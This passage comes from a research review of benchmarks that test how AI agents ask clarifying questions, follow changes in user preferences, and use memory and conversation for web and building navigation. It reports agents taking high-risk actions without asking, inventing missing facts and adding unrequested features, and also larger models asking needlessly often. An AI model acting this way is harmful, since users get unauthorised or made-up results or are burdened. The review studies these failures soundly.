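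Each task has a list of unstated needs, with 524 across all tasks. The agent can meet a need without being told about it, or ask about it. If it does neither, the user eventually states the need. The proactivity score is the share of needs that the agent met or asked about before the user raised them. A separate completeness score is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfies.

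| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 68% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58% | 52% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43% | 62% |

Kimi K2.5 did reasonably complete work but left users to state more than half of their needs. Seed2.0 Pro noticed more of the needs but did worse work. Completeness and proactivity scores differed most in legal tasks that involved handing a case over to a colleague, where agents averaged 84% for completeness and 38% for proactivity. They could draft the document but often didn't check for missing papers or work out who had to do what next.

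To test whether agents use information from earlier tasks, the researchers gave three models only the last task from each group of linked tasks. Proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average. Completeness fell by only 2.5 because the simulated user supplied the missing information. Earlier tasks thus mainly reduced how much the user had to explain.

The proactivity score has a drawback for judging when an agent should ask again. It gives the same credit for asking about a need as for meeting it unprompted, so an agent that asks for the naming convention every time scores as well as one that remembers it, even though a real user would find the repeated questions tiresome.

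### Users who are vague, contradictory or mistaken

Most simulated users answer a good question truthfully. But *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents six kinds of reply, including vague, contradictory and factually wrong ones, and tested whether the agents then asked again or answered. The right decision was to answer after a precise reply or a refusal to say more, and to ask again after any other kind.

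| Model | Precise | Vague | Contradictory | Factually wrong | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 96% | 97% | 84% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 82% | 82% | 70% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 37% | 42% | 39% | 73% |

The paper's main conclusion, that models answer too soon, fits Qwen2.5 7B, but the larger models in the table mostly made the opposite mistake of asking too often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always asked again after a bad reply, but it also asked again after almost two thirds of precise replies, and about as often after the user had refused to say more. The scoring treats a request as settled after one precise reply, so it may count some sensible questions about further goals as mistakes. For example, if the consultant has said which day to travel but not how much to spend, a second question is reasonable.

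Luo and colleagues improved the decisions of two small models by adding a step in which the model guesses what kind of user it has. Together with steps for tracking missing facts and planning, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy from 58% to 88%. Without the guessing step, the average was 82%.

In RegretBench, difficult users affected the length of conversations more than the results. Llama 4 Maverick asked 1.6 questions when the user was cooperative and 2.5 when the user was contradictory, but it got about 77% of meanings right in both cases.

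A false assumption is harder for an agent to handle than a missing detail, because the user can answer every question sincerely and still be wrong. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete an old backup, believing that a newer one exists. Asking which backup to delete would not reveal the mistake, so the agent has to check for the newer one and tell the user that it isn't there. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared false assumptions with missing details, ambiguous wording and unclear intentions. In tasks on operating systems and databases, letting agents ask questions raised success by an average of 20 percentage points when a detail was missing, but by only 8 when the user had assumed something false. Many agents also took high-risk actions without first asking a useful question, doing so in about 70% of the risky tasks with a false assumption or a missing detail.

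In tasks that relied on outside services, letting agents ask questions made results worse. When the wording was ambiguous, scores fell by 25 points on average. Some agents stopped following the strict format the services required after they switched to conversation. Others treated a technical error as a reason to consult the user, then gave up. These failures had more to do with how the agents switched between talking and working than with the questions themselves, and better software around the model might prevent many of them.

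Bao and colleagues also varied the simulated user's personality. Agents succeeded in about 70% of tasks with users who answered vaguely and by instinct, slightly more than with logical, precise users (67%). They did worst with users who avoided giving any details, succeeding in 57% of tasks. These users leave the agent to choose for itself, while even a vague reply usually narrows the possibilities.

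## Experiments in which the user's goals change

In most of those tests, the simulated users' goals never changed, whereas the consultant's meeting moved from Tuesday to Thursday partway through the task.

### How an old preference survives

A stale preference can keep affecting an agent's work in four ways:

- The agent goes on using the old value. It looks for a hotel for Monday night although the consultant has said that the meeting is on Thursday.
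- The agent updates the value but keeps a plan that depended on it. It rebooks the flight and forgets the taxi it ordered for Tuesday morning.
- The agent's record of the conversation contains both values. Agents that work for a long time often need context compaction, which replaces a long conversation history with a shorter summary so that it fits the model's input. The summary might mention a meeting on Tuesday and a meeting on Thursday without showing which came later.
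- The user only implies the change. The consultant remarks that the client is abroad until Wednesday, and the agent has to work out that a Tuesday meeting is now impossible.

The agent would learn something new by asking "Is the meeting still on Tuesday?" only when the consultant has implied the change. In the other three cases, the agent already has the new date but has not fully acted on it.

### Interrupting an agent at work

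*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that a user announces while an agent is working on a website. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on five kinds of site, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. A language model split each task into an opening request and a later message, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The later message adds a requirement that the opening request left out (an addition), corrects a mistake (a revision) or removes an unwanted detail (a retraction).

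The agent first carried out only the opening request, so the researchers could count its actions. They then replayed the run up to 60% of that count, inserted the message and let the agent continue. In the addition tasks, the first runs took 11 to 15 actions on average, so the message typically arrived after about seven to nine actions.

The researchers measured the share of tasks in which the agent satisfied the final request within a given number of actions after the message. This share rose steeply for about 10 actions and then levelled off, so agents that had not adapted by then rarely did so later. When the change was an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks after 10 actions and 55% after 30.

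The researchers also judged the runs without the message against the final request. In these runs, Opus 4.5 completed 13% of the addition tasks and 2% of the revision tasks, compared with 55% and 54% when it received the message. Retractions made less difference to completion rates, presumably because an agent that respects an unnecessary detail can still reach the right result. They mainly helped agents finish sooner.

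So agents do use a message that arrives late. The comparison doesn't show how much harm the change itself did, because that would require a run with the final request from the start. Opus 4.5 would probably have failed some of the tasks even then. An addition is also closer to the late clarifications that Gulati and colleagues inserted into the LHAW tasks than to a change of mind.

In one failed run, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university. The agent opened the map's directions page, entered a starting point and calculated a route. The user then said the journey should start from Randyland instead, but the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent updated the form and recalculated the route before answering.

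The researchers also tested up to three changes in a row, in random combinations of the three types. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | No messages | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 21 | 36 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 15 | 33 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 19 | 33 | 39 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 12 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
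| Mistral Large 3 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

Scores rise from left to right, except that DeepSeek-V3.1 gained nothing from the third message. They rise because each message contains something the agent needs, so the table doesn't show that frequent changes help an agent. A better comparison is between three messages and one message that contains the whole change. Opus 4.5 completed 42% of tasks with three and about 55% with one, which suggests that it does worse when a change arrives in pieces. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different mixtures of changes.

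All six models are at least about a year old. The test is also easy in one respect, because no message makes earlier progress worthless. It has no case like the consultant's ticket for the wrong day.

### The same task with and without changes

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark that gives an agent the same final task both as a single complete request and as a conversation in which the user arrives at it gradually. InterruptBench, which comes from a paper with almost the same title, lacks this comparison.

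The tasks come from existing tests of programming, mathematics, database queries, writing and the use of software tools, and each has its own grader. The researchers represent a task as a set of goals, G, which the user can edit in three ways:

- Adding a goal g turns G into G ∪ {g}.
- Deleting g turns G into G \ {g}.
- Replacing g with g′ turns G into (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}.

The grader judges the agent's answer against the requirements that remain after the user's last edit. Before then, the user introduces two kinds of information that become outdated. A variant is a plausible value that the user later replaces, such as a different programming language. A decoy is a plausible constraint that the user later withdraws. The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. In the consultant's case, "no layovers" would qualify only if the best flight had a layover. After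 the last edit, the user asks for the answer without repeating the current requirements.

In the easy condition, users replaced about one value and withdrew 0.6 constraints per task on average. In the hard condition, they replaced 2.2 values and withdrew 2.5 constraints. The table shows the share of 125 tasks on which each model earned full marks.

| Model | Single request | Easy | Medium | Hard |
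|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |

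Every model lost more than half of its score in the hard condition. The differences between models are too small to rank them, and newer models have since surpassed all eight. The first column also understates the models' ability, because 42 of the 125 tasks involve writing, where full marks are almost unattainable. Gemini 3.5 Flash never earned full marks on those tasks. Of the other 83, it solved 79 from a single request and 33 in the hard condition.

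Long conversations can confuse models even if nothing changes, so the researchers tested the effect of length separately. They gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message, then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed until the conversation had as many turns as the one with changes. Its average score, including partial marks, was 0.734, close to the 0.778 it achieved with a single request and far above the 0.469 it scored with changes. Length alone therefore can't explain the fall. In mathematics, however, the model scored 0.667 in both long conversations and 0.952 with a single request, so the changes did not lower the score any further than length did.

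The experiment doesn't show that outdated information caused the rest of the fall. The control conversation gave the whole request in the first message, while the changing one also required the agent to combine requirements that arrived one at a time. Earlier research found that models lose track of tasks that are revealed gradually. For seven of the eight models, more than half of the fall appeared even in the easy condition, where there was little outdated information to mislead them. A conversation that revealed the same requirements one by one, without changing any, would help separate the two effects.

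Some failures did not involve an old value. When users replaced a value in the tool-use tasks, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong field, as if the consultant had asked to move the outbound flight to Thursday and the agent had moved the return flight. When users deleted a goal, agents often correctly left it out.

### Why a summary or a list helps only partly

Zhang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem, using Qwen3.5-122B on conversations of medium difficulty. They first tested two existing programs that shorten the conversation history, one by keeping a rolling summary and the other by using a form of context compaction.

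| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.367 |
| Rolling summary | 0.354 |
| Context compaction | 0.392 |
| StateForge's list of active requirements | 0.467 |
| The true list of active requirements | 0.549 |
| The final request alone, with no earlier conversation | 0.778 |

The researchers suggest that summaries didn't reliably help because they can contain both an old value and its replacement, leaving the agent to decide which one applies. A summary can also contain a conclusion that the agent drew from the old value, which is hard to recognize as outdated once that value is gone. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't check what the summaries contained.

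The researchers' own program, StateForge, keeps an explicit list of what the user currently wants. After each message, a model called the tracker updates the list. If the user deletes or replaces a requirement, the tracker removes it along with any conclusions that depended on it. To make this possible, the list separates what the user said from what the agent inferred. StateForge then places the list just before the user's latest message in the agent's input. It also checks the format of the final answer and can make the agent try again.

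StateForge raised the score by 0.100, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.171, but the list itself may not have caused the gain. In a later run, the researchers compared StateForge with a plain recap of the conversation that used a similar amount of computation. The recap scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Even with the true list, the agent recovered less than half of what it had lost. It received the list only at the last step, when its input still contained the whole conversation, including every value the user had abandoned. It may have kept following those values or relying on conclusions it had drawn from them, but the experiment doesn't show which.

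The bottom row of the table suggests a simple alternative, starting a new conversation that contains only the final request. This would suit a task like writing a function, where the agent loses little by starting again. It would be less useful to the consultant, whose agent has already bought a ticket and needs to know that. In either case, the new request has to be correct, so the agent should show it to the user first.

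### Changes that the user only implies

The users in InterruptBench and IntentFlux announce every change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that follow from events in a user's life. In one example, a user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but doesn't say that her preference has changed.

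To make these changes realistic, the researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. Participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they expected to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of those six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences, and the researchers set the probability at 15% for their simulated users.

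Figures like these could help estimate the probability of change needed to calculate when to ask again. On average, 2.6 of the six ratings changed in the events that counted, so a given preference changed in at least about 8% of cases. But these changes occurred over two weeks and around an event the person expected to matter, and most preferences are probably far more stable during an afternoon's work on a trip. The estimate also depends heavily on the threshold, since 46% of events would count if a change of two points were enough. The main estimate includes changes that would have happened without any event. The sample was also unusual, with about 87% of participants working in data annotation or AI training and nearly all under 40.

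HorizonBench has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has six months of conversations, with about 4,300 turns on average. In one case, a restaurant owner finds comfort in stories after a break-up. Several events later, including a fire at the restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for encouragement before a radio debate, the model has to choose from five replies, including an inspiring story (the old preference) and a three-step plan (the new one).

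Such changes are not always obvious to people either. The researchers showed annotators the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the life event, then asked them to choose the new preference from five options. At least two of three annotators chose the intended preference for 87% of the 60 questions, and all three did for 70%. A real user might also have kept the old preference after the same event.

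The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations. All 25 models favoured the outdated option when they were wrong, choosing it in 29.2% of wrong answers on average, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen evenly among the four wrong options.

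This excess is small, and nearly all of it comes from the questions generated by OpenAI's o3, one of three models that generated the benchmark's conversations and questions. The outdated option accounted for 38.2% of wrong answers on o3's questions, but only 25.7% and 24.6% on those from the other two models. More consistently, the tested models were slightly less accurate when a preference had changed (25.1%) than when it had not (27.9%). But they scored low even on unchanged preferences, so most of the difficulty had nothing to do with change.

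A smaller experiment gives better evidence that models miss implied changes. For 200 questions, the researchers gave two newer models only the relevant conversations: those that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

| Model | Full history | Relevant conversations only | With the change stated |
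|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 58.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the models weren't failing to find the evidence. One sentence raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, and a paraphrase that didn't name the new preference worked almost as well. GPT-6 Astra still got about half of the questions wrong after the user stated the change.

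Implied changes are also difficult for software that searches old conversations for relevant passages. When Opus 4.5 received the passages found by such software instead of the full history, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to between 40% and 43%. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, slightly less often than a random selection would have. Keyword search relies on shared words, and a conversation about a new job shares few with a question about how to give advice.

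The researchers also told GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to write notes about the user from the relevant conversations and to record any preference that had changed. When the models answered from their notes, they scored 21.5% and 42.0%, lower than when they read the conversations themselves. An agent that relies on its own notes during a long task could lose implied changes in the same way, since it may write down the old preference but not the event that made it obsolete.

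### Memories that mark what is out of date

Some systems keep old preferences in an agent's memory and label them. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write the memory as a list of records. Each record contains a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations where it applies, and whether it is active, superseded (replaced by a newer preference) or retracted (withdrawn by the user). Keeping old records is more complicated than deleting them, but it lets the agent recognise a withdrawn preference if it comes up again in other words.

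On a test of personalised answers, agents with HabitusMem were right 54% of the time with one underlying model and 48% with another. This was nearly five points better than the best rival memory system, but below the 57% and roughly 53% that agents reached with the full history. Most of the benefit came from training the memory writer to select information for the current request. The labels for evidence, scope and status contributed little, since a version trained without them was only one or two points less accurate.

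A smaller test shows why labelling a preference as retracted may not be enough. The researchers wrote ten short histories in which the user withdrew a preference, and HabitusMem marked all ten correctly. Two agents then read the records, but one answered only one of the ten questions correctly and the other answered only two. With superseded preferences, each agent answered nine out of ten correctly. Retractions may be harder to follow because the agent gets only the old preference and a warning not to use it, whereas a superseded preference comes with a replacement. Ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference is large.

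Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, studied agents that rely too heavily on what they remember about a user. One of their five tasks tests whether the agent follows a user's updated preference. For example, a user who once disliked music theory later asks to study chord progressions, and the agent should recommend material on harmony. The conversations have only about ten turns, so an agent could easily read the whole history.

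Given the full conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference in 16% of cases. All seven memory systems the researchers tested raised this share, to between 22% and 49%. With Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, the share was already 56% given the full conversation, and four of the seven systems raised it.

The researchers also checked which preferences the memory systems had retrieved for Qwen3-8B. One system, Mem0, retrieved only the new preference in 28% of cases, and the model answered correctly in 53% of those. When Mem0 retrieved both the old and the new preference, accuracy fell to 26%. Another system, A-Mem, retrieved both in nearly every case, and the model was right 24% of the time. These systems store and retrieve separate memories, so the result doesn't apply directly to context compaction, but it supports the idea that an old preference can reduce accuracy even when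 the agent also has the new one.

### Whether the agent could have asked

None of these experiments measured whether an agent would do better if it asked the user about an old preference.

| Test | How the agent learns of the change | Could it ask whether a preference still holds? |
|---|---|---|
| InterruptBench | The user sends a message during the task | The procedure includes no questions from the agent |
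| IntentFlux, main tasks | The user announces edits from a prepared list | The user sticks to the list |
| IntentFlux, tasks with live tools | The user announces changes in conversation | A simulated user is present, but the researchers didn't measure asking |
| HorizonBench | The user mentions a life event | No, the questions are multiple choice |
| HabitusMem, tool-use tasks | The agent reads a memory of earlier interactions | A simulated user replies, but the instructions discourage asking |
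| MemSyco-Bench | The user stated the change earlier in the conversation | No, the agent has to answer a final request |

The instructions in the HabitusMem experiment told agents not to ask for information that was already in memory. This avoids repeated questions, but gives an agent with an outdated record no reason to check it. In the researchers' example, a user asks for dog food without naming a brand, and the agent fills in the brand and delivery address from memory. If the user had moved house since the last order without mentioning it, the agent would send the food to the old address.

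In one version of MemSyco-Bench, the researchers ask "Are you sure?" after the agent answers. This lowered accuracy in all the settings they tested for updated preferences. But the question challenged the agent without giving it new information, so the result does not show what effect it would have for the agent to ask the user a question.

The low scores therefore describe agents that could not check with the user. Two of the experiments suggest how much a true answer from the user might have helped. In HorizonBench, the sentence stating the change is what a user might say if the agent asked, so the gains of 11 and 22 points are a rough estimate of what a well-aimed question could achieve. This estimate assumes that the agent asks about the right preference and that the user already knows the new one. A model that misses the significance of a life event may also have no reason to ask.

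In the IntentFlux tasks with live tools, Qwen3.5-122B's average score was 0.594 when the user announced changes but never restated the full request. It rose to 0.720 when the user restated the full request at the end, slightly above the 0.697 for a request that never changed. The restatement helped the model meet more of the requirements, but the share of tasks completed perfectly was 19% in all three conditions. An agent could obtain the same restatement by listing the requirements it has inferred and asking the user to correct them.

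## Benchmarks of navigation by conversation

In navigation by conversation, a user directs an agent through websites, apps or a building over several turns. The first request gives only part of the goal, and the user supplies the rest later, either unprompted or when the agent asks. For example, the user might say "Find me flights to Chicago", look at the results and then say "Take the early one". The first benchmarks of this kind were recordings of one person guiding another. Later ones let the agent ask a simulated user questions.

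### Two web datasets from 2024

*WEBLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024) defined the task of navigation by conversation for web browsers. Eight trained annotators worked in pairs. One played the user and typed requests, while the other controlled the browser and could reply in a chat window. The 2,337 recordings cover 155 real websites and average 43 steps, counting each message or browser action as one step.

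To score a model, the researchers show it a recording up to some step and have it predict what the person at the browser did next. A prediction of the wrong type, such as a click where the person sent a message, scores 0. For a click on the right kind of element, the score is the area that the predicted and actual elements share, divided by the total area they cover. For a message, the score depends on how many short strings of characters match the original. The overall score is an average over all steps. Lù and colleagues did not measure how many tasks a model completed, because the user's goal isn't fully defined at the start and develops during the conversation.

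Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-turn Instruction Following for Conversational Web Agents*, built the MT-Mind2Web dataset by turning single instructions from Mind2Web into conversations, rather than recording new ones. Mind2Web pairs each instruction with the clicks and typing that carry it out. They grouped instructions for the same website, used ChatGPT to split the long ones into parts of about four actions each, and had people check the splits. Then they reworded the parts so that each relied on the ones before it. In one session, the user asks the agent to check wrestling tickets, then to "book one" between $50 and $100, then adds "Also Adele's concert tickets in Las Vegas". The agent has to work out that "one" is a wrestling ticket and that the user wants tickets for the concert too. The dataset has 720 sessions with about five instructions each.

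A session like this can produce more history than a small model can process, since it includes every page the agent has visited. The researchers' method, Self-MAP, stores each past step as a separate memory. Before each action, it retrieves the memories that best match the current instruction and recent actions, removes irrelevant parts of the stored pages, and adds a short explanation of why each past action made sense. On tasks it had not seen in training, a small model with Self-MAP got every action right for 24.7% of instructions, compared with 18.4% for the best rival methods. The sessions don't test whether such a memory would retrieve a preference the user has since changed, because the instructions come from splitting up complete requests, so later ones add details or start a new task but don't take anything back.

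### Why a recording can't test a question

Suppose a recording shows a person clicking "Search" on a flight site, but the agent being tested instead asks "Which airport are you leaving from?" WebLINX scores the question 0 because the person didn't send a message at that step. The question may still have been a good one, since the person at the browser may have guessed the airport or remembered it from an earlier session.

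If the person asked a question at that step, the agent gets credit for similar wording. "Where will you fly from?" would only partially match "Which airport are you leaving from?", although both would get the same answer. An agent that repeated the person's question word for word would get full marks even if the question was pointless.

The main problem, which better scoring wouldn't solve, is that nobody replies to the agent. The next step comes from the recording whatever the agent asks, so researchers can't measure the value of information, which is the difference between the result with an answer and the result without one. MT-Mind2Web has the same limitation and is further limited because its users only give instructions and its agents only act. Recordings are still useful for training agents and for studying what people ask, but testing whether an agent's own question helps requires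 a user who can answer it.

### Terse, rambling and contradictory users

*InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build websites rather than navigate them. At each step, the agent can ask the user a question, write code, inspect the site in a browser or submit it. The researchers rewrote 101 complete requests in four styles, making 404 tasks. A terse user gives only the basic function, a rambling one buries the requirements in chatter, an intuitive one describes feelings and impressions instead of technical details, and a contradictory one makes requests that conflict. The simulated user stays in character and answers only what the agent asks.

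The score is the share of requirements that the finished site meets, with more weight on those that are harder to build.

| Model | Terse | Rambling | Intuitive | Contradictory | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 27% | 54% | 36% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27% | 49% | 38% | 39% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 43% | 34% | 36% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22% | 40% | 26% | 30% | 0.94 |

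Every model did worst with the terse user, who left the most to ask about, and best with the rambling user, whose message contained the requirements somewhere. Yet Qwen3.6-Plus, which had the highest overall score, asked roughly one question per hundred tasks. GPT-4.1 mini asked most often and scored low, but it is a weaker coder, so its scores don't show that questions are useless. Fewer than 40% of the models' questions identified a hidden requirement.

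Wang and colleagues also checked whether sites contained features that nobody had requested, and found them in 62% of Qwen3.6-Plus's tasks and 24% of GPT-4.1 mini's. They suggest that models write extra code to make up for missing requirements instead of asking. The amount of code each model writes explains the pattern at least as well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite asked as rarely as Qwen3.6-Plus but added unrequested features in only 28% of tasks, and its sites averaged 137 lines of code, a tenth as many as Qwen3.6-Plus's.

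The contradictory user is easier to satisfy than a user with conflicting goals. If the agent points out the contradiction, this user briefly defends it, then gives the one correct requirement from the original request. The consultant, who wants a flight that is both cheap and early, has no single correct requirement to give.

### Unclear, impossible and risky requests

An agent working in real apps may also have to report that a request is impossible, or get approval before doing something expensive. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, test these situations along with ordinary clarification. Their 516 tasks use simulated versions of nine popular apps, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. Each task requires one of three types of exchange or a combination of them:

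- The request is underspecified. The user wants to return a shirt bought last week, but there are several.
- The request is infeasible. The larger size is out of stock, so the agent has to say so and find out what the user wants instead.
- The request needs confirmation. The price has gone up, and the user has to approve the purchase.

The researchers made these tasks by changing ones that an agent could complete alone. They deleted part of the instruction or altered the contents of the apps, and wrote down the missing knowledge as pairs of questions and answers. If the agent's question matches one of the pairs, the simulated user gives the answer. Otherwise, it deflects with something like "Please decide it yourself". A manual check of 312 replies found four that were wrong.

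To succeed, an agent must leave the apps in the right state and ask every necessary question. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 48.6% of the tasks. It completed about 62% of the infeasible tasks, 61% of those that needed confirmation, 50% of the underspecified ones and 36% of the combinations. Combining exchanges doesn't seem to add much difficulty of its own, since an agent with independent 62% and 50% chances of handling two exchanges would handle both 31% of the time, which is close to the 36% observed.

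In one test, GPT-5.5 completed 78% of tasks when its instructions included the knowledge it otherwise had to get from the user, and 13% when the user refused to answer anything. Under normal conditions it completed 42%, but this figure counts only tasks in which it also asked all the questions.

Opus 4.7 got its 48.6% by writing code to operate the apps. When it called the apps' functions one at a time, it completed only 27.3%. So a low score doesn't necessarily reflect poor judgement about when to ask. Chen and colleagues found several other sources of failure, including agents that noticed a problem but invented the missing fact, and agents that asked compound questions and then matched the answers to the wrong questions.

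The researchers chose not to penalise extra questions, because an agent may ask something sensible that isn't on the list. But this means an agent could score well while pestering the user.

### What to look up and what to ask

A personal assistant should already know some of the details a request leaves out. If the consultant says "Book my usual hotel in Chicago", the agent can find the hotel in past bookings, but not the dates of a trip the consultant has never mentioned. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple and Ohio State University, separates these cases. The agent operates 26 simulated iPhone apps for a fictional user, Jordan Avery, and can read a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done. Each missing detail in the 130 tasks is either inferable, meaning the log contains the answer, or ask-only, meaning only Jordan knows it.

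In one task, Jordan says a friend paid for both their tickets to a show and asks the agent to pay back Jordan's share. The agent has to ask which friend and how much to send. In another, Jordan wants a round trip but gives no dates. One agent that failed this task booked the dates the app had filled in, never treating them as something to decide.

Recall and precision mean much the same as in HiL-Bench, but details count as gaps only if they are ask-only. The researchers ran two of the seven models a second time with instructions to look for gaps and ask about them before starting work.

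| Model | Tasks completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 76% | 51% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 74% | 42% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | 54% | 74% | 82% | 85% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26% | 62% | 29% | 21% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking first | 35% | 66% | 65% | 69% | 61% |

Asking first helped both models a great deal, and Sonnet 5 with this step outperformed Opus 5 without it. Judging from the recall and precision figures, the step led Sonnet 5 to ask about roughly 70 more of the details it needed, but also to make roughly 110 more unnecessary requests. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much each request bothers Jordan, which the benchmark doesn't estimate.

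A round of questions at the start works better in iPrefBench than in HiL-Bench, where most gaps appear only after work begins. An iPrefBench agent that compares the request with the log can often see immediately what is missing. The exceptions are 13 tasks in which Jordan's preferred option turns out to be unavailable. Agents asked 2.3 times their average number of questions in those tasks, so they responded better to a visible obstacle than to a gap they had to notice.

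More history made agents less likely to ask, even about details the history didn't contain. Qwen3.8-27B asked about 34% of the ask-only details when it had no history and 21% when it had the full log. In its reasoning, it often considered asking but then justified a guess based on past behaviour.

The benchmark probably separates preferences an agent can look up from those it must ask about more clearly than real life does. Where Jordan's log contained weak or mixed evidence of a preference, reviewers edited the log until the preference was clear. For preferences the agent can learn only by asking, they also tried to choose answers that differed from the app's default, so guessing the default fails more often than it might with a real user. Jordan is the only user, so the results don't show how well agents would interpret other people's habits.

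Ten tasks include a preference that has changed. For example, Jordan might have booked window seats for years but aisle seats in recent months, so the agent should choose the aisle. The benchmark treats this preference as inferable, so an agent that asks "Do you still want the aisle?" loses precision. That penalty is reasonable when the recent bookings are all for aisle seats, but it would also apply if they were mixed, when the question could be worth asking.

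### Finding the right room

Researchers studied navigation by conversation in buildings before they studied it on the web. Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, recruited pairs of online workers to explore three-dimensional scans of 83 houses. One worker, the navigator, received a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant", which described at least two rooms. The other, the guide, saw what the navigator saw, along with the next five steps of the shortest route. The navigator could stop and ask for help at any time.

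Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation is a set of 2,050 conversations between a navigator and a guide, with about three questions each. Navigators needed to ask more than once partly because they took 25 steps on average, and the guide could see only five at a time. An answer like "go left at the zebra" also stops being useful once the navigator has passed the zebra. The questions could be very simple because the guide already knew where the navigator was. In a sample of 100 conversations, nearly a quarter of the navigators' messages had almost no content, such as "Ok, now where?"

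Thomason and colleagues' agent reads a conversation between two people and continues the walk from where the last answer was given. Its score is how many metres closer it gets to the goal, so the test does not measure whether the agent can ask questions itself. *RMM* (2020), which trained one model to ask questions and another to answer them, pointed out that the dataset included no way to evaluate a live exchange.

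*DialNav* (Han, Min and colleagues, 2025) made the navigator's questions matter more by hiding the navigator's position from the guide. The guide knows the house but has to work out where the navigator is from what the navigator says. The researchers recorded 2,231 searches by pairs of people under this rule. The pairs exchanged fewer questions and answers than in the 2019 dataset, 1.9 on average, but used about 130 words per search compared with 82, so counting questions alone would understate how demanding the conversations were. Navigators described their surroundings in 97% of first questions.

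The researchers then trained models to play both roles. The table shows how often the navigator stopped in the right room.

| Houses | No conversation | With conversation | Guide knows the navigator's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 18% | 27% | 31% |
| New, validation set | 15% | 14% | 20% |
| New, test set | 13% | 12% | 17% |

Talking helped in familiar houses but not in new ones. The guide's estimate of the navigator's position was wrong by about 22 metres on average, while the shortest route averaged about 31 metres, so many of its directions must have started from the wrong place. When the guide was given the true position, the conversation helped in new houses too. The models also gained little from talking more than three or four times per search. Han and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the models, which were small and specialised, so a person might still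 have something useful to say after the fourth question.

### How many questions a robot needs

*VL-LN Bench* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent an instruction as short as "Search for the chair" in a house that contains several chairs. The agent can ask what the chair looks like, which way to go, or whether the chair in front of it is the right one. A simulated user built from GPT-4o and fixed rules answers using a full description of the house. Directions cover only the next four metres of the route, so the agent has to keep asking to be guided all the way. The agent succeeds if it stops within 25 centimetres of a spot with a suitable view of the right chair.

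The benchmark has its own measure of how useful the questions are. If s₀ is the success rate with no questions and sᵢ is the rate with up to i questions, the score for a limit of n is the average improvement:

MSP = [(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₀) + … + (sₙ − s₀)] / n

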